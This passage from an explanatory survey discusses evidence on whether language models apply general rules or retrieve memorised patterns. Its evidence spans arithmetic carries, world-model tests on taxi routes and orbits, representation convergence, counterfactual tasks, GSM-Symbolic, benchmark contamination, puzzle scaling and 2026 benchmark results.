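Claude learned to add and to explain addition from different examples, and predicting text doesn't require the explanation to match the method. Most written explanations of addition describe carrying, so a model that predicts text well will describe it too. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence that it follows a general rule.

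If the model wrote out the columns before answering, each digit it wrote would become part of its input, so a written 1 could then affect the next column.

### Longer numbers

Two-digit sums can't show whether a model has a rule that works at any length. Longer sums are a better test, but they are especially awkward for a model that writes from left to right. For example, 49,999 + 50,000 is 99,999, but 49,999 + 50,001 is 100,000, so the model has to account for the last column before it can write the first digit. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes this problem and a common remedy, which is to write the digits in reverse order so that carries move in the same direction as the text.

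*AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading chatbot models from 2025 and found that all did poorly when the numbers were long enough. Two kinds of mistake made up 92% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88% of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 63% of those by GPT-5. In one, the model misaligns the numbers and adds the wrong columns. These errors often recur at regular intervals as the numbers get longer, probably because some models read several digits as one token. In the other, the model gets a borderline carry wrong, for instance by carrying a 1 when two digits add to only 9.

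The borderline errors were mostly independent of each other. If a model makes one with probability p in each borderline column, it makes none in a sum with n such columns with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A column is borderline if its two digits add up to 9 or 10, as 19 of the 100 possible pairs do, so a sum of random 100-digit numbers has about 19 borderline columns. With p = 1%, the model would make no borderline errors in 83% of 100-digit sums, but in only 15% of 1,000-digit sums.

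These mistakes look more like the occasional errors of a mostly correct method than the failures of a lookup table, which would have no entry for almost any long sum. They are also what we'd expect if a model estimates whether a column will carry instead of calculating it, because an estimate is least reliable near the boundary. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but as long as p is above zero, accuracy will eventually fall as the numbers get longer.

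*The Shape of Addition* (2026) found a matching pattern inside language models that were adding several numbers at once. The models' activations form a cluster for each possible answer digit, and each cluster divides according to the carry from the column to the right. Errors are most common when activations fall between clusters. The activations therefore encode the carry, but not always clearly enough to put the answer on the correct side of a boundary.

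Small networks can learn to handle carries more systematically. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports that in five-digit addition, which has 10 billion possible questions, a transformer learns each digit of the answer separately. The paper divides the task into simple steps, such as adding a pair of digits and checking for a carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained to multiply four-digit numbers, with a space before each digit of the answer. The network stored the carry for the next digit at each space and arranged the possible carries in a ring.

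According to the paper, that result doesn't contradict the finding that language models add without carrying, because the training data of large models never required systematic carrying. If so, the heuristics in Llama and GPT-J are due more to the sums in the ordinary text they were trained on than to any limit on what a transformer can learn.

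## Whether learned representations form a consistent model of the world

Othello-GPT represents the board in its activations and uses that representation to predict moves, but this doesn't mean that everything it computes fits together into one model of the game. Someone can know the right turn at every junction on the way to work without having a map of the town, and the difference may not show until a closed road forces them to find another route.

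A consistent model has one internal state for each situation, however the situation came about, and the same rules always apply in that state. Accurate predictions and successful probes aren't enough to show that a system has such a model.

### A town with four streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed two tests for worlds that work like a finite-state automaton, in which the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. Board games and street maps are examples.

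Suppose a town has five corners in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from west to east, with a two-way street between each corner and the next. Every trip starts at corner 3 and consists of the moves "east" and "west". The trips "east" and "east, west, east" both end at corner 4, so the same moves can follow either. The compression test checks whether a network allows the same continuations after both.

The distinction test uses trips that end in different places, such as "west", which ends at corner 2, and "east", which ends at corner 4. A driver can go either way from both corners, so a single move can't separate them. But "east, east" is possible from corner 2, while from corner 4 it runs off the end of the road. A network passes if it allows "east, east" after the trip "west" and rejects it after the trip "east". John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s that, in an automaton with no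 duplicate states, every pair of states has a continuation that is possible from only one of them.

A network that always allows both moves passes the compression test, because it treats all trips alike, but fails the distinction test. It would still look fairly good if we checked only the next move, since both moves are legal at three of the five corners. Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme example, a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random suggests a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

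### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and calculated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. They trained transformers on the routes, written as lists of compass directions, without showing them the map. One transformer trained on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly changed the distances to imitate traffic, and a third on routes that wandered at random. Given new pairs of start and end points, the transformer trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

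| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds location | Compression score | Distinction score | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest with altered distances | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
| Random | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The distinction score here is the share of separating continuations that the network handled correctly. To create detours, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's turn with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

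With detours at only 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 40 turns, so roughly a third of the trips would have included a detour. Nearly a third failed, so a single detour was apparently often enough to make a route invalid.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-route network's routes. They kept the intersections in their true places and added a false street only when they couldn't fit a route onto the real streets. The map had flyovers crossing other streets, and streets labelled north-west that ran east. As a control, they took correct routes and changed turns at random, at the network's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors weren't just random.

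The narrow training data explain some of the low scores. A network trained only on shortest routes gets no evidence that a legal but roundabout turn is possible, and this lowers its distinction score. The narrow data explain its low compression score less well, because the shortest way to finish a trip doesn't depend on how the driver reached the current corner.

The random-route network is a less convincing example of a network without a map. It distinguished places almost perfectly, and it still completed 97% of trips when random turns replaced half of its own. The compression test is also strict. It counts a turn as allowed only if the network gives it a probability above 1%, so a turn with a probability of 1.1% after one trip and 0.9% after another counts as an inconsistency. The researchers also tried other thresholds, so borderline cases probably don't explain all the inconsistencies.

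They found a similar pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games did well on both tests and one trained on championship games did badly. Varied training data seem to help a network learn a consistent model, as they helped Li and Webb's small transformers learn abstract rules.

Language models can also be inconsistent on problems they solve. GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved every three-seat seating puzzle whose clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. It scored 21% on compression, a measure of this consistency.

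### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the law behind them. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

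The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it on a few known forces and checked its predictions for the rest. If a network already represents whatever determines the force, it should need only a few examples to find the pattern.

Given 1% of the forces in our solar system as examples, the model predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. For a simple nearest-neighbour method given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

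The odd formulas show that the network wasn't applying one law everywhere. The network doesn't necessarily contain those formulas, though, because a formula search always returns something, and the result can be nonsense when the predictions follow no simple law.

A planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its orbit, so the training data contained almost no information about that mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem with the test by supplying two known forces for each test system. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose masses do affect their paths. The best formula in that experiment was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which still differs from Newton's law.

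Fine-tuning is also an indirect way to find out what a network represents, because it shows what the network learns easily from new examples. A network could represent distance accurately but still learn a poor formula for force. The network in this study was also small and had been trained only on coordinates. Vafa and colleagues ran a brief test on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), with mostly poor results, but they used only five solar systems and didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces.

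In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame much of the failure on how Vafa and colleagues encoded the data, which was to divide each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and make each interval a separate token. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those of distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe of the trained network recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. A network that doesn't represent position accurately can't accurately calculate distance, or the force that depends on it.

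Liu and colleagues trained new networks on coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added to make the predictions more stable. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use:

| Positions available | Probe for force (R²) | Probe for the ellipse's shape (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Two positions are enough to apply Newton's law, because over a short time Δt

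next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration.

For example, suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0), the time step is 0.2, and the sun's pull gives an acceleration of (−1, 0). The formula predicts (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to them, so it has to compute the acceleration. Given 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and extend it, which gave better long-range predictions.

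A transformer can apparently learn either Kepler's model or Newton's, so one that fails a test for Newton's law hasn't necessarily learned only unrelated heuristics. But Liu and colleagues used linear probes but no causal interventions. Their task was also easier than the original, because the sun's pull at a given distance was the same in every system.

### The same picture from different networks

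Two networks can produce identical outputs in very different ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour. One picture therefore shows all of a network's outputs, and researchers can also draw each neuron's response as a picture.

One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website that bred new networks from the pictures people chose because they liked them. It draws a nearly symmetric skull. The researchers used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layout but new random weights, to reproduce the skull.

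To draw a symmetric picture, a network can calculate each pixel's distance from the centre line and use it for both sides, or learn the two sides separately. Symmetry appeared in the early layers of the bred network, but only at the output of the trained one. Changing a single weight in the bred network could alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas changing single weights in the trained network distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured", because it splits one concept into separate pieces, and "entangled", because things that should be independent affect each other. They found the same contrast with two other pictures and with a more standard kind of neuron.

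*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fractured representations in terms of interventions. Two networks can match on every output we observe and still produce different outputs when we change something inside them.

The skull example is good evidence that networks can behave identically without having similar internals, but it is little help in judging how common fractured representations are in large models. The network was trained on every pixel of a single picture, so there were no new cases to generalise to and finding the symmetry would have helped little. A language model can store only a small fraction of its training text, so sharing information between cases helps it much more. Gradient descent may also not be the cause of the fracturing. In an earlier study, networks bred towards a fixed target picture became bloated too, so the problem may come from aiming directly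 at a fixed target.

For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mainly on uneven behaviour and on studies of bags of heuristics. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. They note that GPT-4 might have a single procedure for counting, or enough separate procedures to cover both cases. They also accept that enough data might unify a fractured representation, perhaps through a process like grokking.

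### Do different networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks become more alike as they improve, even if they train on different kinds of data. It hypothesizes that they are converging on a statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

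They tested this with 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the pictures to image models and the captions to language models. For each picture i, they listed the ten others with the most similar activations, Aᵢ, and made a matching list for its caption, Bᵢ. The score is the average share of items that the two lists have in common:

score = average of |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / 10.

Huh and colleagues measured how many of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in an image model matched its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. A photograph with two matches scores 0.2. Better language models generally had higher scores, but the highest was only 0.16, or about 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Random lists would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, which is 0.1 shared neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a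 real difference.

They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealised world for one kind of training, in which a network learns which things tend to occur together. There, the similarity of a and b approaches, up to a constant,

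log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

If stations and trains each occur in 1% of scenes and occur together in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as expected by chance (0.005 / 0.0001), and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 3.9. The value is the same for pictures and captions if both record exactly the same things. Real captions leave a lot out, and Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions gave higher scores.

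The apparent convergence depends heavily on the measure used. Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items instead of only the nearest neighbours. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) pointed out that larger models can get higher scores by chance, and that picking the best match from many pairs of layers raises the scores further. To correct for this, they compared the scores with those from shuffled data. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this removed most of the trend with model size for CKA and other global measures, but not for measures of shared neighbours. As models grew, their representations became more alike in which items were close together, but not in how close they were.

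That correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best score among many layers can itself remove a global trend, so they consider global convergence an open question.

Similar designs may explain part of the resemblance. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that untrained models were more alike (CKA score 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The trained models were most alike in how they processed the input and less alike in the later steps that produced an answer. This is a serious problem for comparisons between language models, but less so for comparisons between pictures and captions, because an untrained network has no information about which captions describe similar scenes.

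*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the similarity may be spurious correlation. It also argues, much as Yetman does, that we need to know how a system uses its states before we can say what they represent.

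Even a perfect score for shared neighbours wouldn't show that two networks have a consistent model of the world. Both could represent corner 2 as close to corner 3 and still allow impossible trips. To rule that out, researchers would have to compare what the networks predict after each move. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), convergence is largely unexplored in models that predict the effects of actions.

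### How a representation can be partial

Suppose a network learns about the town with four streets from trips that rarely turn back. One of its activations records the current corner, and the network uses it to choose legal moves. But the network ignores the occasional "west" in a trip that mostly goes east, so after "east, west, east" the activation indicates corner 5 instead of corner 4.

On ordinary trips, a probe can read the corner from the activation almost perfectly, and changing the activation changes the next move in the right way. The activation therefore meets Yetman's conditions for a representation, at least on those trips. But the network fails the compression test because it allows different continuations after "east" and "east, west, east", which end at the same corner.

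In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues also took a network trained to predict Othello moves and fine-tuned it to predict the whole board. Its predicted boards often had some squares wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. The original training had rewarded the network for predicting moves, so recording details that would matter only many moves later, if at all, did little to improve its performance.

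The information such networks record can still be useful for other tasks. After fine-tuning, a transformer pretrained on Othello games could tell which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights. To find out how complete a network's record is, researchers need to change the record and follow the effects over many moves, because they can't distinguish corner 2 from corner 4 by the next move alone.

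## How networks handle problems unlike their training data

A network that retrieves stored answers should become less accurate as problems become less like its training examples, whereas one that has learned a general rule should be about equally accurate wherever the rule applies. Researchers can test this without examining the network's weights, which is useful because companies rarely share the weights of their strongest models with outsiders.

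Networks seem to do better on familiar problems. Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022 that language models were better at arithmetic with numbers that appeared more often in their training data. But unfamiliar problems are often also harder, and harder problems cause more mistakes whatever the method, so a good test makes a problem less familiar without making it much harder.

### Arithmetic in base 9

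In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. In the simplest one, they asked language models to add two-digit numbers in bases other than 10.

In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and the columns count ones, nines and eighty-ones. To add 36 and 58, we add 6 and 8 to get fourteen, which is one nine and five ones, so we write 5 and carry 1. Then 3, 5 and the carried 1 make nine, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. The answer is 105, whereas the same digits in base 10 give 94. The carrying procedure is almost the same in both bases, but a store of base-10 sums would give the wrong answer here.

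GPT-4's accuracy varied widely between bases:

| Base | Answering directly | Working step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples | Naming the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82% | 60% | nearly 100% | 98% |
| 9 | 23% | 39% | 88% | 90% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 11 | 38% | 57% | 87% | 91% |
| 16 | 63% | 74% | 89% | 100% |

The last column is a check on whether GPT-4 understood the instructions. For example, the number after 28 in base 9 is 30. GPT-4 usually got this right, so misunderstanding the base doesn't explain most of its wrong sums.

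GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rare. We'd expect this if GPT-4 retrieved its answers, but also if it used a bag of heuristics tied to particular bases. Rules that use GPT-J's number circles, for instance, would help little in base 9. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-4 adds in a similar way.

The worked examples count against the simplest retrieval account. There are 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9, so 16 examples can supply few of the answers, but they can show a procedure, which GPT-4 could evidently follow most of the time. GPT-4 was more capable than its first score suggested, but it needed the examples to use that ability.

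The other tasks gave equally mixed results. GPT-4 could tell whether a four-move chess opening was legal 88% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the knights and bishops swapped starting places. Guessing would score 50%. In a test of logical deduction, its accuracy fell much less, from 99% to 83%, when the researchers rewrote the premises to contradict common sense. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model, as the mixed view predicts. They also concede that some altered tasks may be harder in themselves, since base 11, for example, has an extra digit to keep track of.

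Newer models can solve problems in an unfamiliar base by writing out more steps. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) includes one response in which a model adds 66 and 50 in base 7. It converts them to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds these to get 83, and converts the sum back to base 7, getting the correct answer, 146. The conversion is a general procedure, but the model still adds in the familiar base. A single response doesn't show how often this works.

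Unusual wording can still cause errors. *Semantic Deception* (2025) describes a disguised addition problem that OpenAI's o3 correctly recognised as 34,825 + 6,071, but the model then answered 9,496 instead of 40,896. It made this mistake after it had finished the unfamiliar part of the task, which was recognising the sum. The paper reports that this was a single trial.

### School problems with new names and numbers

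A less drastic test keeps the rules and changes the details. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics word problems, and turned them into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They then filled in each template in 50 ways. The new problems need the same steps as the originals, so a model that understands the steps should score about the same on both.

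Of the 25 models, 22 had lower average scores on the new versions. Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to 79%, while GPT-4o scored about 95% on both. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

Other researchers think many of these drops could be due to chance. On a sample of only 100 questions, a model with an 80% chance of getting each one right will typically score about four points above or below 80%. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the original questions as exact. In a later version of the paper, they accept that the drops aren't statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, though they stand by their own.

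Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. They also found that the new versions of the questions contained larger numbers than the originals. When they accounted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

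Follow-up tests suggest that the remaining models failed for different reasons. Microsoft's Phi-2 did as well on the new problems as on the old ones when it wrote a short program to do the calculation, so its weakness was probably arithmetic. Gemma 2B's performance no longer changed significantly between old and new problems when the worked examples in its prompt began by listing the known quantities. The researchers found no better explanation for the failures of Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B than reliance on learned patterns.

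This weakens the original conclusion but does not refute it. A real drop could be too small to detect with 100 questions, and all 20 models had fewer than 30 billion weights.

In a second experiment, which Długosz and colleagues didn't repeat, Mirzadeh and colleagues found stronger evidence. They added a remark to each problem that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

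Average accuracy fell from 81% to 18% for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, from 95% to 63% for GPT-4o and from 93% to 77% for o1-preview, the strongest model in the study. These drops are too large to be due to chance. The most likely explanation is that the models rely on a surface cue. School problems rarely include numbers the pupil doesn't need, so a model can do well in training by using every number in the problem.

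Some of the mistakes may be reasonable guesses about what the question meant, since people also assume that a questioner mentions things for a reason. But that doesn't excuse all of them. In one problem the prices were current and the question was what to pay now, yet o1-preview reduced them by 10% because the text said prices had been 10% lower last year.

The o1-preview model did much better when the extra information mattered. With two more relevant clauses in each problem, which usually meant more steps, accuracy fell to 42% for Gemma 2 9B and 88% for GPT-4o, but o1-preview still scored 94%. It could solve longer problems of this kind, even though irrelevant remarks led it to make mistakes. A network could easily have both a general method for solving the problems and a tendency to use every number in them.

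### When the test is in the training data

The original GSM8K questions are on the web, so models may have trained on them, which researchers call contamination. Contamination makes a model look more general than it is, and it could explain why some models did better on the original questions than on the new versions. As the experiments with planted text showed, even one copy of a test question in the training data can raise a model's score on that question.

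Comparing scores on old and new tests can reveal contamination if we know how hard the tests are. The AIME is an American mathematics competition with new questions every year. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) points out that people scored higher on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 questions, but language models scored lower. The 2025 questions were probably not harder, so the models may have seen more of the 2024 questions in training.

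OpenAI found a more direct case when it audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. This benchmark tests whether models can fix faults in real software projects, and each fix is checked automatically. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that some of the problems were in leading models' training data.

Remembering a solution could raise a model's score, but the audit also found errors that could lower it. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

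### Longer puzzles

Puzzles offer a way to avoid contamination, because researchers can make them larger without changing the rules. Shojaee and colleagues used four, including the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with a third peg to help, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least

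2ⁿ − 1

moves, so five disks take 31 and ten take 1,023. A short rule solves the puzzle at any size.

Shojaee and colleagues tested models that write out long reasoning before answering, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. On small puzzles, the reasoning models did no better than versions without the written reasoning. They did better on medium-sized puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero on sufficiently large ones. Near that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, though most were well below their output limits. The researchers conclude that such models fail to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

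One reply is that the test partly measured how much a model can write. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that researchers need tests that can "distinguish reasoning from typing". It recommends accepting answers other than a full list of moves, such as a program that solves the puzzle.

Claude could write at most 64,000 tokens. If each move takes ten tokens, a full solution for 12 disks needs about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks needs about 82,000, so even a model with a perfect method would fail at 13 disks. But the solutions in Claude's written reasoning were nearly always wrong from eight disks upwards. Eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, so the output limit can't be the main reason for those failures.

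Occasional slips don't fully explain these failures either. Claude almost always solved puzzles with five disks. If it solved 97% of them and its chance of a slip at each move stayed the same, it would have solved about 78% of puzzles with eight disks. It solved fewer, so it evidently became less reliable at each move as the puzzle grew. In one comparison, it made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong within 50 moves with twelve.

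Another objection is that some of the puzzles were impossible. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, and certain combinations may not be left together. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that N pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three with all the larger groups, so the puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution, and failures on them are not evidence about the models' abilities. However, Claude also failed with three pairs and a boat for two, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

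Shojaee and colleagues suggest that Claude did so much better at the Tower of Hanoi than at River Crossing because solutions to larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. This guess is plausible and would support the retrieval view, but they had no access to the training data. The puzzles also differ in other ways, since the Tower of Hanoi has a simple repeating rule and River Crossing requires more trial and error.

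"The Illusion of Thinking" describes as surprising its finding that giving models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. This is less surprising if the models already knew the algorithm, since the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses. Repeating the instructions won't help a model that can't carry out hundreds of steps accurately. The result is better evidence that the models have trouble with long calculations than that they lack a method.

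### Written reasoning on unfamiliar problems

Nobody can say exactly how far a puzzle is from a commercial model's training data, but researchers experimenting with small models can choose the training data themselves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) describes models trained from scratch in an artificial environment, so that each test could differ from the training data in a known way. "Chain of thought" usually means the steps that a model writes before its answer.

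The tests varied the task, the length and the format. For example, a test of length might give a three-step problem to a model trained only on two-step problems. The written reasoning became less reliable as the tests moved further from the training data, which is what we would expect if the models relied on retrieval. The paper calls the reasoning a "brittle mirage" outside the range of the training data.

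The same approach can give the opposite result. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 study by Ahuja and colleagues that trained models only on sentences whose subject and verb were next to each other, as in "the keys are". The models still chose the right verb form when many words separated the two, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". They had learned a rule from the simplest cases and applied it to a kind of sentence they had never seen.

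Small models can therefore generalise beyond their training data in one domain and fail in another. Li and Webb's experiments suggest that this depends partly on how varied the training data are, since their networks learned abstract rules only when the data were varied enough. Results from a narrow artificial data set may not predict well how a model trained on much of the web will behave. It is also harder to tell which problems are unfamiliar to such a model.

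For large models, the amount of written reasoning can matter more than the type of problem. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports how often models got the first 15 digits of a calculation right. GPT-5 did so for 14% of multiplications with its reasoning set to the minimum and 98% with it set to the maximum. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only from 21% to 42%.

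GPT-5's second score shows that it could multiply when allowed to write out steps, although someone who saw only the first score would probably conclude that it couldn't. Written steps let a transformer do more calculation than its fixed number of layers allows for a single token, so a failure without them is weak evidence that a model lacks a procedure.

### New problems in 2026

By autumn 2026, the best models were solving many problems whose answers weren't publicly available. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's visual puzzles, tests systems in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports two scores for the model from the same day in September, 62.7% and 99.9%.

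The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its moves. The lower score used the standard harness, which the foundation prefers for comparing models. The higher one used a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model over a long session. More than a third of the possible marks therefore depended on the harness rather than the network's weights. The lower score should not be taken as the limit of what the network had learned, and the higher one should not be credited to the network alone.

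Models have improved similarly in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems in July 2025. Epoch has since corrected the set and reduced it to 43. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new version and that Epoch no longer considers the set hard enough to separate the best models. The rise is too large for the corrections to explain most of it.

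In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI's announcement, includes formal proofs for many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) says that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, as OpenAI acknowledges. We also can't tell from the number of manuscripts how often the model failed.

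If a proof is correct and really new, the model can't have retrieved it whole. That rules out an exact lookup table and makes fuzzy retrieval of finished answers very unlikely. It also counts against any version of the sceptical view in which models fail at everything that isn't close to a stored solution. But three other explanations remain possible, and none requires the network itself to have a general method for the whole problem.

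A system may succeed because of its tools. Phi-2 no longer had trouble with large numbers when it wrote programs for a computer to run, though its weights hadn't changed. The network only had to choose the right operations, and the computer could carry them out on numbers of any reasonable size.

It may also succeed through search. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof at each attempt, and Lean can recognise one. After 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

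1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

Search on this scale can make an unreliable model look reliable. But search can't work with random guesses, because there are far too many possible texts. We would still have to explain how the network came up with a correct proof as often as one time in a hundred.

Finally, the model may combine methods it has seen separately. It could retrieve a technique from one paper and a lemma from another, and only their combination would be new. Mathematicians often work this way too, so calling it recombination doesn't show that it isn't reasoning. Chang and colleagues' notion of coverage could in principle distinguish the cases, but nobody can yet calculate it for a model trained on much of the world's published mathematics.
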